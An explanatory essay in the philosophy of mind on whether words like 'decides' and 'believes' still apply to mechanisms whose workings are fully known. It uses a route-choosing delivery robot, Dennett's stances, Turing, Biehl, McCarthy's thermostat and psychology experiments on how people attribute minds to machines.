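# Whether agency concepts apply to fully explained mechanisms or only to phenomena not yet understood

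## What is the question, and what counts as a full explanation?

Agency is the capacity to act, and people describe agents with words such as "decide," "choose," "want," "believe" and "intend." Philosophers disagree about whether these words still apply to a thing once somebody works out exactly how it operates. Some hold that a system can still decide and want things after it is fully understood. Others would reserve the words for whatever people do when they decide, which nobody has fully explained, and would not apply them to a device whose behavior merely resembles it. The dispute belongs mainly to the philosophy of mind and action, with evidence from psychology and biology. Computer programs are a common example because they do complicated things and their makers can read every line of code.

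A delivery robot has to take a parcel across town. Its program holds a map with a travel time for each street. It adds up the times along two routes and gets 12 minutes for A and 9 for B. It then compares the totals and sends the route with the lower total to the motors, and the robot sets off along B. If roadworks had added five minutes to route B, its total would have been 14 and the robot would have taken A. The engineer who wrote the program knows all of this. Did the robot decide to take route B?

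People can agree on how the robot behaves and still disagree about whether it decides, so the dispute is partly about a word. But the answer also affects what has been explained. If the robot decides, the engineer already has a complete explanation of one very simple decision, and people who want to understand deciding can start there and work up to more complex ones. If it doesn't, the engineer has explained a machine that picks routes, and deciding is as unexplained as before.

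### Keeping the word or holding it back

Decision, choice, goal, belief, desire and intention are *agency concepts*, which people use to describe something as an agent. On the *retaining view*, an agency concept can still apply to a mechanism that people fully understand. Someone who holds this view may still deny that the robot decides, perhaps because it is too simple or has no beliefs, but not just because the engineer knows how it works. In *Problem kategorii decyzji w kontekście naturalistycznego paradygmatu nauk społecznych*, Łukomski uses the theory of control to defend a version of this view for human beings, according to which a decision is a functional aspect of the mind, fully inside the causal structure of the world, and more than a useful fiction for explaining behaviour.

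On the *reserving view*, people should keep the concept of agency for the phenomenon they do not yet understand and should not apply it to an understood mechanism that resembles it. Two quite different motives lead people to this view.

One is that "decides" marks the place where explanation runs out. People say the cat decided to leave the room because they have nothing better to say about the cat's brain, and with the brain's workings in hand they would have no use for the word. In the forum thread *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a player of the board game go described something close to this. When the program GnuGo played under a handicap, the player could feel where it was heading and beat it soundly. On even terms it felt much less predictable. (The player reports no new knowledge of GnuGo's code between the two kinds of game. Only the ability to predict it had changed, which already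 suggests that "understanding how it works" covers more than one thing.)

The other motive is that people learn the word "decide" from human cases, which nobody understands as well as the engineer understands the robot. Anyone who calls the robot's comparison a decision assumes that human deciding is, underneath, the same sort of process. That may be true, but we don't yet have the evidence to show it.

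In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a complaint of this kind about artificial intelligence research. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he criticized programmers who name a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He wrote that such a programmer is "merely begging the question" and should call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it performs part of understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats another of McDermott's examples, a program that represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second node G1073 makes the program appear to know much less about happiness.

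The robot does better under this test than the programs McDermott criticized. Suppose its engineers had named their routine DECIDE_ROUTE. If they renamed it G0034, it would still add up the times, pick the quicker route and switch when the roadworks arrive. The new name no longer suggests that the robot decides, but the robot's ability is unchanged, and people can then argue about whether that ability amounts to deciding.

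The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had a more permissive rule for such words. A theorist who calls some event inside a system a signal or a command takes out "a loan of intelligence", because a signal needs something to read it and a command needs something to understand it. The theorist repays the loan by finding parts that do the reading without any understanding. The engineer meets this standard, since adding and comparing require no decider inside the robot. The word therefore seems harmless as engineering shorthand, but this doesn't show that the robot's comparison and a person's decision are the same kind of thing. A reserver with McDermott's worry can accept that the loan has been repaid and still hold off on using the word.

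The premise about where the words come from is weaker for "agent" than for "decide". Markus Schlosser notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* that the earliest recorded English use of "agent" is in an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. Schlosser also reports an argument by Sims (2019) that the adult concept of an agent gets its referent from an early disposition to treat agents as a distinct kind of entity, so nobody can learn what an agent is just by analysing the word. That argument suits a reserver who wants to wait for evidence, but it also stops the reserver from ruling out the robot in advance.

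The two motives would have different consequences if neuroscientists one day explained a human decision as thoroughly as the engineer can explain the robot. Anyone who reserved "decides" for the unexplained would have to stop applying it to people, while those who reserved it for the human phenomenon would keep applying it to people, whatever the mechanism turned out to be. The second group would then have a factual question about whether the robot's mechanism is of the same kind.

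### Description, prediction and grasp

A *mechanism* is a system whose behaviour results from the organised interaction of its parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, quotes the best-known definition, by Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in which the parts are organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. A *mechanistic explanation* accounts for a system's behaviour by its parts, what they do and how they are arranged. To show why arrangement matters, the entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the same however the grains lie, with a mantle clock, whose parts can't be swapped around without affecting how it works. The robot is like the clock. If its program compared the totals before adding up the times,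 it would contain the same operations but pick routes at random, or not at all.

The same entry separates how something came to be from what inside it produces its behaviour now. Historically, the robot takes the lower total because a company wanted fast deliveries and an engineer typed "less than". It also does so because a comparison controls the motors, and this second kind of explanation is at stake when people ask whether an understood mechanism can decide.

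Even so, a person who claims to know exactly how something works might be claiming any of these:

- *Description*: knowing all the parts and all the rules they follow.
- *Prediction*: being able to say in practice, with the time and tools at hand, what the system will do.
- *Grasp*: seeing why these parts, in this arrangement, yield this behaviour. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, finds something like this in the Greek *episteme*, the good of being able to "grasp" or "see" how the parts of the world are systematically related.

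The robot's engineer has a complete description of it, can predict what it will do, and understands why it does it. This makes the robot a clear but slightly misleading example, because a person can have one of these without having all three. A technician given only the unlabeled machine instructions would have a complete description, but might not notice that the numbers are minutes. A shopkeeper on route B who has watched the robot pass for a year can predict that it will come by except on market days, but may know nothing about what is inside it. When the engineer is at home without today's traffic figures, she understands why the robot does what it does but can't predict which way it will go this morning.

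Philosophers of science have long discussed prediction without explanation. The entry on mechanistic explanation gives two standard examples. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun are enough to calculate the pole's height, but they don't explain why it is that tall. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

The three differ much more in chess. A simple chess program lists its legal moves, the replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at the end and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. A competent programmer can describe all of this and grasp why it leads to good moves. But with about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead (two for each side) already means 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 positions, too many for a programmer to work through by hand. Dennett remarked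 in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. Running a copy on a second machine would predict every move without improving anyone's grasp of the program. A strong player who has never seen the code can often guess the next move by looking for the best one.

In the cases so far, somebody understands the system. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described systems that nobody understood at the time. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games, but they knew of no such short list for go. A neural network that plays go well has learned an enormous number of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and compute every step, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew felt able to say how the network chose one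 move over another. Researchers did understand the short code that trained it. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that human understanding needs a compact description, and that some systems may not have one.

This is a problem for anyone who reserves "decides" for the unexplained, because it is unclear which kind of explanation would make the word inapplicable. If description is enough, the go network never decided anything, even though it baffled everyone who looked inside. If the test is prediction, a chess program decides when it plays a beginner, who cannot predict its moves, and decides less as its opponents get better at predicting them. Grasp seems the most promising test, but people differ in what they grasp, so the same program could count as deciding for one engineer but not for another. These problems affect McDermott's worry less, because it depends only on nobody yet understanding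 human decisions the way the engineer understands the robot.

### Intentional explanation and the three stances

An *intentional explanation* explains behaviour by citing beliefs, desires, goals or reasons. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. An intentional explanation of the robot's behaviour is that it took route B because it wanted to arrive early and believed B was quicker. This covers the same event as the explanation in terms of totals and motors, and people can find it useful without agreeing on whether it is literally true.

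Dennett's three stances are three ways to predict what a system will do. He introduced them from the perspective of someone playing against a chess computer.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. People mostly reserve this stance for breakdowns, such as when the robot won't move because its battery is flat. Someone taking the *design stance* predicts from what the system is designed to do, assuming that its parts work. Dennett's example is predicting that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. The engineer who predicts route B by reading the robot's code also takes the design stance. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out its goals and information, and predicts that it will do whatever makes most sense given those. A person who knows only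 that the robot is in a hurry and has a good map can predict route B this way.

Both shortcuts can fail. The design stance can give wrong predictions when a part is faulty, such as a loose wire, and the intentional stance can do so when the design itself is flawed. If the engineer had typed "greater than" by mistake, the robot would have taken the slow route every time, as its program required, and the person who credited it with good sense would have been wrong every time. A person can also change stance at will. In Dennett's example, the same person uses the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

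In this early paper Dennett gives the retaining view less support than one might expect. He calls the choice of stance pragmatic, and he sets aside the question of whether the computer *really* has beliefs, since the predictions are the same whether one speaks of its beliefs or of its "information-store". He also expects the intentional stance to be useful where prediction from the design or the physics is impractical. A reserver could agree with all of this. Dennett later defends the stance with a much stronger claim, that even a perfect physical predictor would miss something without it.

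### Compatibilism and eliminativism

*Compatibilism* here means the view that real choice or agency is consistent with a complete causal explanation of behaviour. A compatibilist can read the full neural history of someone's choice between two jobs and still say that the person chose. Dennett's treatment of the chess computer is similar: he thinks people can treat it as a rational opponent whether or not its operations are deterministic. *Eliminativism* about a concept is the view that it refers to nothing real and that people should stop using it to describe the world. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine came close to this when they banned the language of belief and desire from the science of behaviour. As Dennett tells it, Quine feared that theorists who used this language would be assuming intelligence they could never explain, while Skinner thought the assumption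 was worthless to begin with.

These positions are distinct from the two views about the robot. An eliminativist and a reserver will both refuse to say that the robot decides, but the reserver thinks that deciding is real, while the eliminativist thinks that people don't decide either. A compatibilist might also refuse, arguing that choosing requires beliefs and the robot has none. And a reserver with McDermott's worry can be a compatibilist who expects human decisions to have a complete mechanism but notes that nobody has found it yet.

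### Starting from human action

Part of the difficulty with the robot comes from how philosophers usually define agency. They take deliberate human action as the model case, a habit that the entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to Aristotle. On the standard view, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson and which Schlosser sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. If someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as the person's action because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Acting intentionally means acting for a reason, typically a goal and a view about how to reach it. On the most common theory, the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions must also cause the action in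 the right way.

The robot seems to fit the outline. Its goal is early delivery, its stored estimate for B is 9 minutes, and together these lead it to take B. If successful prediction is enough for having beliefs, there is no obvious reason to deny that this estimate is one. Most defenders of the theory also require internal states that really represent the world, but they disagree about what representing is. Davidson thought it required language, which excludes the robot as well as cats and newborns.

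That seems too strict, since a cat that pounces on a mouse and an infant who reaches for a toy are surely doing something. Pacherie argues in *Agency* (2026) that starting from intentional agency makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary kinds. Accounts that start from simpler kinds of agency disagree about the robot. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), whom Schlosser discusses, define a minimal agency that requires an organism to regulate its own interactions with its surroundings and maintain its own metabolism. Bacteria meet this definition, but the robot doesn't, even though it plans routes. John Hyman, whose theory is the subject of *On Action and Integration* (2025), takes an action to be the causing of a change by a substance. By that standard the robot acts, but so does a stone that breaks a window, even though the stone makes no decision. Some philosophers in the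 Kantian tradition reject the whole approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, they think agency should be studied from the agent's own perspective. If they are right, the engineer has been looking for agency in the wrong place.

The standard theory has trouble accounting for decisions even in people. If deciding to take a job is an intentional action, the person seems to need a prior intention to decide to take it, which would mean they had already made up their mind. Schlosser describes Alfred Mele's proposed solution, in which the person intends only to settle the question and does so by deciding one way or the other. The robot has something that at least plays a similar role. Its routine starts whenever there are two routes and neither has been selected, and it stops once one of them is being sent to the motors. Whether this counts as an intention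 to settle the question depends on what an intention is, which the engineer cannot learn from the code.

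## Do we see agents only where the mechanism is unknown?

A shopkeeper sees a delivery robot turn away from roadworks and says it decided to go the other way. An engineer sees the same turn and says the total for one route was lower than the total for the other. The *ignorance thesis* attributes this difference to what each of them knows. It holds that people apply agency concepts to a thing because they don't know its mechanistic explanation, or know it but can't use it. If this is true of everything, including people, then "decided" only fills a gap in the shopkeeper's knowledge, whether the shopkeeper is describing the robot or a customer.

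The idea is old, but its best-known sources concern different things (freedom, intelligence, action), and most of them support something weaker than this.

### Spinoza's stone and Turing's chess player

In the *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza wrote that people think they are free because they are aware of their actions but not of the causes. His examples were an infant who believes it freely wants milk and a drunk who believes he freely chooses to say things he will later regret. In a 1674 letter, he wrote that if a thrown stone could think as it flew, and was aware of its own effort to keep moving, it would believe it kept going only because it wanted to.

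Spinoza's account explains why people believe that their decisions have no causes, but it doesn't show that there are no decisions. In the passage about the infant and the drunk, he also says that a decision of the mind and a determination of the body are one thing, considered in two ways. On that view, someone who learned all the causes of one of their own decisions would stop believing it was uncaused, but they would still have made it.

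In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing addressed this question for intelligence rather than agency. He wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. They feel little temptation to do so if they can explain and predict its behaviour, or if they see "little underlying plan" in it. One person might therefore find a machine intelligent while another did not, because "the second man would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

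When programmable computers were barely available, Turing tried out a chess program by having an operator work through its rules with pencil and paper. A weak player in another room faced either this "paper machine" or another weak player, and might find it hard to tell which. Turing reported that playing such a machine gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive. In a 1952 radio discussion, he added that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, they no longer regard it as thinking but as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

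Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, takes this to mean that intelligence is what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one whose application depends partly on how observers respond. On a response-dependence theory of colour, the standard example, a tomato is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. In Proudfoot's version for machines, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in Turing's imitation game, where the interrogator questions a hidden computer and a hidden human and tries to tell them apart.

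If Proudfoot is right about Turing's remarks, an engineer who understands a machine would lose the impression that it is intelligent, but the machine would still be intelligent. The average interrogator is not an expert on artificial intelligence and may not look behind the scenes, so someone who knows the code is like someone who looks at a tomato under blue light. The tomato doesn't look red to them, but it is still red. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, also argues that a concept that depends on observers' reactions need not be merely subjective, since not every observer's reaction counts and the machine's own properties matter too.

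In a related pattern called the *AI effect*, people stop treating an ability, such as playing good chess, as a sign of intelligence once a computer has it. The usual explanation is that the feat looks dull once somebody has explained it, but most people who were unimpressed by chess programs never learned how they worked. Knowing that a machine was playing may have been enough. Turing suspected that people dislike the thought of having intellectual rivals. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self perceptions*, by contrast, participants came to see agency and experience as less uniquely human after reading a language model's responses.

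### Biehl's definition of action

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, applies the idea to action and formalizes it mathematically. He observes that people use "action" for events that come from a limited region, such as an animal's body, whose workings they can't see or don't understand well. They do not call a sunrise an action. People in ancient Rome took lightning for the act of a god, but few people do now that physicists can explain it. Biehl believes that if people could keep track of everything in a brain, the brain's activity would look to them like an apple falling to the ground.

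His formal setting is a simple artificial world. It consists of cells that each have a value at every moment, and fixed rules give the next values, either with certainty or with set probabilities. An *entity* is a pattern of values, spread over some cells and moments, that hangs together. Biehl suggests that a pattern hangs together if every part of it makes the other parts more probable, as the sight of an arm makes it more likely that there is a body attached. For every way of dividing the pattern into parts, this must hold:

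probability of the whole pattern ÷ product of the probabilities of its parts > 1

Suppose two parts each appear with probability 0.1 and appear together with probability 0.08. If they were independent, they would appear together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The ratio of these two joint probabilities is 0.08 ÷ 0.01 = 8, so the parts tend to appear together. For independent parts, the ratio would be 1.

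An entity then acts at a given moment if the rules also permit another history of the world, containing an entity that meets three conditions:

- The two entities occupy the same cells at that moment.
- Everything outside those cells is the same in both histories at that moment.
- The two entities differ at the next moment.

Suppose an entity has an inner and an outer cell, and the outer cell always takes the value the inner cell held a moment earlier. Two histories are identical except that the inner cell holds 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A moment later, the outer cell holds 1 in the first history and 0 in the second. The entity has acted, because no observer elsewhere in that world could have known which value was coming, since the observer's own state was the same in both histories.

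Biehl starts from the observer's ignorance, but an entity can still act when the rules of its world are completely known. That depends on whether anything outside the entity reflects its current state. Suppose nothing in the delivery robot's world happens by chance, and the engineer installs a screen that always shows the robot's complete internal state. Then no two permitted histories have the same surroundings but a different robot, so by this definition the robot no longer acts. Yet it still adds up the times and takes the quicker route exactly as before, and it seems strange that a screen could determine whether it acts.

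Biehl points out that if actions were just events that no observer could explain, truly random events would be the purest actions. He wants to avoid this result because nothing inside the entity caused those events. One remedy would be to require that an outsider who could see everything, including the hidden states, could predict the action. Biehl leaves this requirement out and relies instead on random events not being parts of entities. With either approach, an action must have a hidden source as well as being unexplained. On Biehl's working definition, an agent must also perceive and pursue goals, but he does not define goals.

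### A claim about people, about words or about the world?

The ignorance thesis can be a claim about psychology, that people tend to see agents where they can't explain what is happening and tend to stop seeing them once they can. It can be a claim about meaning, that "decides" means something like "does this in a way I can't explain". Or it can be a claim about what exists, that the world contains no decisions, only mechanisms that somebody has yet to understand. The psychological claim could be true even if the other two were false.

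Dice are a problem for the claim about meaning, because people don't say that a fair die decides to land on four, even though nobody can predict how it will land. A defender might reply that people understand dice well enough to know there is no more to find out, but that reply works less well for weather. Most people caught in a storm have no idea why it turned north, and they still don't think it chose to. Turing's remark about an underlying plan would rule out both cases, but then ignorance is not enough, because the appearance of a plan is also part of what makes people use the word.

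A choice can also be predictable. A woman has ordered the mushroom soup at the same restaurant every week for ten years, and her friends could order for her, but she still chooses it. This example doesn't show that the mechanism behind a choice can be known, because her friends know her habits and nothing about her neurons.

Suppose a neuroscientist says, "She decided on the soup, and here is exactly how her brain did it." People may doubt that the neuroscientist is right, but they have no trouble understanding the sentence. If "decided" partly meant "in a way nobody can explain", the sentence would be a contradiction, like "he's a bachelor, and this is his wife". Suppose also that Turing's chess player says that the machine decides, and the operator, who knows the rules, says that it doesn't. They would surely think that they disagreed, but on this definition each would be reporting only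 what they personally can explain, and they could both be right. And if the player then learned the rules and was persuaded, the player would naturally say "it never decided anything", not "it has just stopped deciding".

The claim about existence draws on the many things that once seemed to be agents, such as rivers, storms and the sun. But people learned that lightning was not an act of Zeus by finding that charge builds up in clouds, and that nothing there registers who has misbehaved or aims at them. What they learned about the mechanism ruled out a goal. An explanation of how a cat tracks a mouse would instead describe a process that registers where the mouse is and moves the cat towards it. The lightning case therefore gives no reason to expect that every explanation will show there was no agent.

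Something can be real even if people first believed in it to fill a gap in their understanding. In the 1840s astronomers could not account for the path of Uranus, so Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to account for the path of Mercury, but it doesn't exist. Both proposals filled the same kind of gap, so astronomers had to look for the planets to find out which was real. People who reserve "decides" for the unexplained would need to investigate explained systems in a similar way before concluding that they never decide.

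### Do people stop seeing agents once they know the mechanism?

The psychological claim has to be tested with experiments. In the best-known one, in 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a two-and-a-half-minute film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moving around a box, and asked 34 of them to write down what happened. Adleberg (2013) recounts in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged* that 33 of the 34 described the shapes as agents. The other described the film in geometric terms, though she called a triangle "he" near the end.

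Adleberg thinks viewers of Heider and Simmel's film saw the shapes as agents because the shapes' movements had no obvious physical cause. Shapes that glide in straight lines at constant speed, as if something had pushed them, do not usually look like agents. But a triangle that jittered at random would be at least as hard to explain, and the shapes in the film also seemed to respond to one another. Viewers may have been reacting to that. They also saw agents even though they presumably knew they were watching a film of shapes.

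Another experiment that Adleberg describes also suggests that people respond to cues. Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols (2011) think that people are inclined to see an agent when something has eyes, moves, or behaves in a way that doesn't follow from obvious physical causes. They gave people two seconds to accept or reject pairings of a thing and a property. People accepted that insects feel pain, happiness or anger in 70% of trials, compared with 10% for plants and 6% for vehicles. The experiment tested judgments about feelings, not choices. Still, the results don't fit well with the simple view that we see agents wherever we don't know the mechanism, since few people could explain how a plant turns towards the light and most still don't think it has a mind.

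*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz and colleagues, 2010) better supports the thesis. When the researchers made nonhuman things seem less predictable, or gave people more incentive to master them, people attributed more humanlike qualities to them. In a final study, thinking of something in humanlike terms made it seem easier to predict and understand. So people seem to attribute minds to things they are struggling to understand. But the researchers changed how predictable things seemed, which is different from explaining how they work.

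A person may also know the mechanism but be unable to use it at that moment. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes seeing a mind in a machine as a shortcut for explaining its behaviour, which people use especially when they are under heavy mental load. An engineer who is late for a meeting might not have time to think about the totals, and so might say that the robot "wants" to go down the wrong street.

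Some evidence suggests that it is hard to think of something as a mechanism and as a mind at the same time. In a brain-imaging study reported by Adleberg, Jack and colleagues gave people either stories and videos about other people's mental states or puzzles about physical objects, such as whether a flare fired straight up from a moving snowmobile will land in front of it if the driver then brakes. Thinking about minds was associated with more activity in one network of brain regions and less in another, and thinking about objects with the reverse. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) found a similar conflict in judgements about free will and blame. These results don't show that someone who has understood a mechanism will later refuse to call it an agent.

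To test whether people see agents only where the mechanism is unknown, researchers have to tell people how something works and then ask what they think of it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, did this with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They assigned 470 adults in the United States, none with specialist knowledge of computing, to watch either no video or one of three videos of up to five minutes. Based on Dennett's three stances, one video explained how the models produce text, one described what they are useful for, and one presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

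Chen and colleagues found that the video about the mechanism had no effect on people's ratings of a model's mental capacities. Those ratings should have fallen if knowledge of a mechanism removes the impression of a mind. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The pattern was the same when they repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new people and a shorter list of capacities. The mechanism video did make people slightly more careful with a model's answers. When an answer contradicted itself, people who had watched this video went along with it 57% of the time, against 62% for participants overall.

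The result is weaker evidence against the ignorance thesis than it looks. Intentions, beliefs and free will belonged to a group of capacities that averaged only 1.62 among people who had not seen the companion video. The scale starts at 1, so the mechanism video could hardly have lowered these ratings. Capacities such as reasoning and remembering averaged 4.47 and had room to fall, but they aren't the most important ones for agency. A five-minute video also leaves people knowing far less about the robot than the engineer does.

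Survey evidence is also mixed. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of experience to ChatGPT, and that frequent users did so more. Familiarity with a system evidently doesn't have to make it seem less like a mind, although using a chatbot every day teaches people little about how it works. But Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) note in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that ordinary people's views of these systems' mental states often differ from experts' views. Experts know more about the mechanism, but they also differ from the public in training, interests and professional caution.

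In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) argue that knowing how an AI system works often doesn't remove the impression that it has a mind. They compare this to a placebo that helps patients who know it is a placebo. Their main tool is the *Garland test*, which a system passes if people attribute consciousness to it while knowing it is artificial. In the strong version, people also know how the system works in reasonable technical detail.

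Most of the evidence Pollak and colleagues give bears on the weaker version of the test. They cite Nass and Moon (2000), who found that people respond socially to computers they know to be machines, but people can know that something is a machine without knowing how it works. They also cite a study by Straten and colleagues (2020) in which children learned that a robot lacked human psychological capacities. The children then saw it as less human in some respects and trusted it less on some measures, but felt just as close to it. This suggests that information can change what people believe about a machine without changing some of their feelings towards it. Only the strong version bears on the ignorance thesis, and it requires people who understand a system about as well as its makers do.

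### Leibniz's mill and Searle's room

Philosophers have relied for centuries on what people feel when they look inside a machine. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to imagine a human body enlarged until they could walk around in it as in a mill. They would find only "parts pushing one another" and nothing to explain a perception. John Searle (1980) imagined an English speaker in a room who gives suitable replies to Chinese messages by following a very long list of instructions. The person does not understand Chinese, and Searle found the idea that the whole room does absurd.

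Adleberg argues that thought experiments like Searle's Chinese room are rigged. People who think of a system as a mechanism are unlikely to see it as an agent, and therefore unlikely to think it is conscious. Searle describes the instructions and the person who follows them, so readers think of the room as a mechanism. If he had described only its conversations, they might have found it easier to believe that the room had a mind. Since the choice of description doesn't affect whether the room is conscious, Adleberg concludes that readers' intuitions are no guide to that question.

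The argument is most persuasive when the system is a human being. Leibniz's visitor is walking around inside a person, and a person still has a mind when described as machinery. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" makes the same point. Lightning strikes a dead tree and turns it into an exact physical copy of Davidson, which moves into his house and continues writing his articles. Readers who know where the copy came from think of it as a collection of particles and doubt that it has thoughts, but Davidson's friends, who don't know, have no such doubts.

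A rival explanation for these intuitions comes from David Barnett (2008), who suggested that people refuse to see a mind in anything they think of as made of other things, and a mechanistic description always draws attention to the parts. Adleberg answers with an experiment by Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres (1999), who replaced Heider and Simmel's single shapes with groups of shapes. Viewers still attributed intentions to each group and counted it as one character. But the shapes in a group moved together, so viewers may have seen each group as one object.

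A more serious difficulty is that a description of a mechanism can contain relevant evidence. Someone who sees the ventriloquist's hand inside the dummy rightly stops thinking that the dummy is talking. Searle could say that his description likewise shows that nothing in the room understands Chinese. To answer him, Adleberg has to separate the effect of what readers learn from the effect of thinking about parts at all. Adleberg proposed an experiment that would do this fairly well. Everyone would read the same full description of the room, but some would see pictures of the person inside looking up instructions, while others would see the room from outside as it talked with Chinese speakers. If the first group was less willing to attribute a mind to the room, the cause could not be a difference in what the groups had been told about the mechanism.

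Even a clear result would not show that the room has a mind. Adleberg compares thinking about parts and thinking about minds to a microphone and an infrared detector that share one power supply. The detector is off while the microphone is on, so its lack of a signal isn't evidence that there is no infrared light. People may likewise overlook minds when they think about parts, but they also see minds that aren't there when the parts are hidden, as they do with the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film. How the robot looks, whether from the pavement or with the lid off, is therefore not reliable evidence of whether it decides.

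If "decides" were like "red" on the response-dependence theory, people's reactions in normal conditions would help to settle whether something decides, and the experiments would bear more directly on when agency words are correct. But someone would first have to specify the normal conditions. Turing put his interrogator in a separate room from the machine, while Leibniz had his visitor walk among the machine's parts. Surveying people in both positions would not establish which is the right one to judge from.

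## Why say a program decides when its code is known?

The engineer who wrote the delivery robot's program can explain every turn the robot makes in terms of times, totals and motors. Yet programmers regularly say things like "it thinks the bridge is closed" about code they wrote themselves, so people don't use agency concepts only to cover gaps in their knowledge. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that programmers are often right to talk this way.

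McCarthy asked separately whether such a statement is legitimate and whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine that it would give about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely. Anyone can open a thermostat and check which state corresponds to which belief, though they could predict its behavior well without mentioning beliefs. People can't check a stranger's brain this way, and they could hardly predict the stranger's behavior without considering what the stranger believes and wants.

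This account is a retaining view, on which agency concepts are more useful when the mechanism is unknown, but learning the mechanism doesn't make them false. Its weak point is that somebody has to know what information "decides" gives about a person, and a reserver will say that nobody does yet. McCarthy thought people who use the word commit themselves to much less than that, and much of his paper tries to specify what they do commit themselves to.

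McCarthy's thermostat switches the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He credited it with one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He did not credit it with beliefs about other subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs. He admitted that he described the thermostat this way partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) explains why he kept such a trivial example. If people only had thermostats to think about, they wouldn't bother with the concept of belief, just as they wouldn't bother with numbers if every set they dealt with had one member. But a number system works better if it includes the number one, and the thermostat is the corresponding simple case for belief, while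 a stone, like zero, is the case with none.

Ascribing beliefs to machines is useful when something breaks. Once, when it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, people wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. In fact, a stuck valve had kept a controller from turning off the hot water. A householder can think of all three faults without knowing how any of the parts work. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so helps whoever has to fix it. He justified this by saying that people may think of the disconnected equipment as a broken heating system and not just as a collection of parts.

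He also ascribed mental qualities one at a time, without first asking whether a machine has a mind. The robot can believe that route B takes 9 minutes even if it has no sense of humour. For the same reason, he thought Dennett had credited the chess programs of the day with too much. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* ascribes to them beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general.

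### Six reasons, and what a faster computer would do to them

McCarthy then imagined a program for which someone has the complete listing. In principle they can find out everything it will do by simulating it, without any concept of belief. He gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway, which apply to the robot roughly like this:

1. Knowing the code doesn't tell the engineer what is in the robot's memory right now, and "it believes route B is blocked" may be the simplest way to express what she can find out.
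2. A simulation of the robot and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly, or she might lack the traffic data to start it.
3. Beliefs allow general statements about the robot that no finite number of simulations could establish.
4. The robot's beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with repairs. If the robot goes to the wrong house, the engineer can guess that it has a false belief about the address, and then look only for whatever put the wrong address in its memory.
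6. The best way to describe how two programs differ may be to say that they believe different things.

McCarthy called all of these reasons epistemological, because they come from limits on what people can find out and use. This raises the question of how many would still apply if the engineer had unlimited computing power.

A faster computer would solve the problem of slow simulations, but she still wouldn't know what data the robot received this morning. She could run the program from every possible starting state without learning which was the real one. To learn that, she would also need a live readout of the robot's memory and surroundings.

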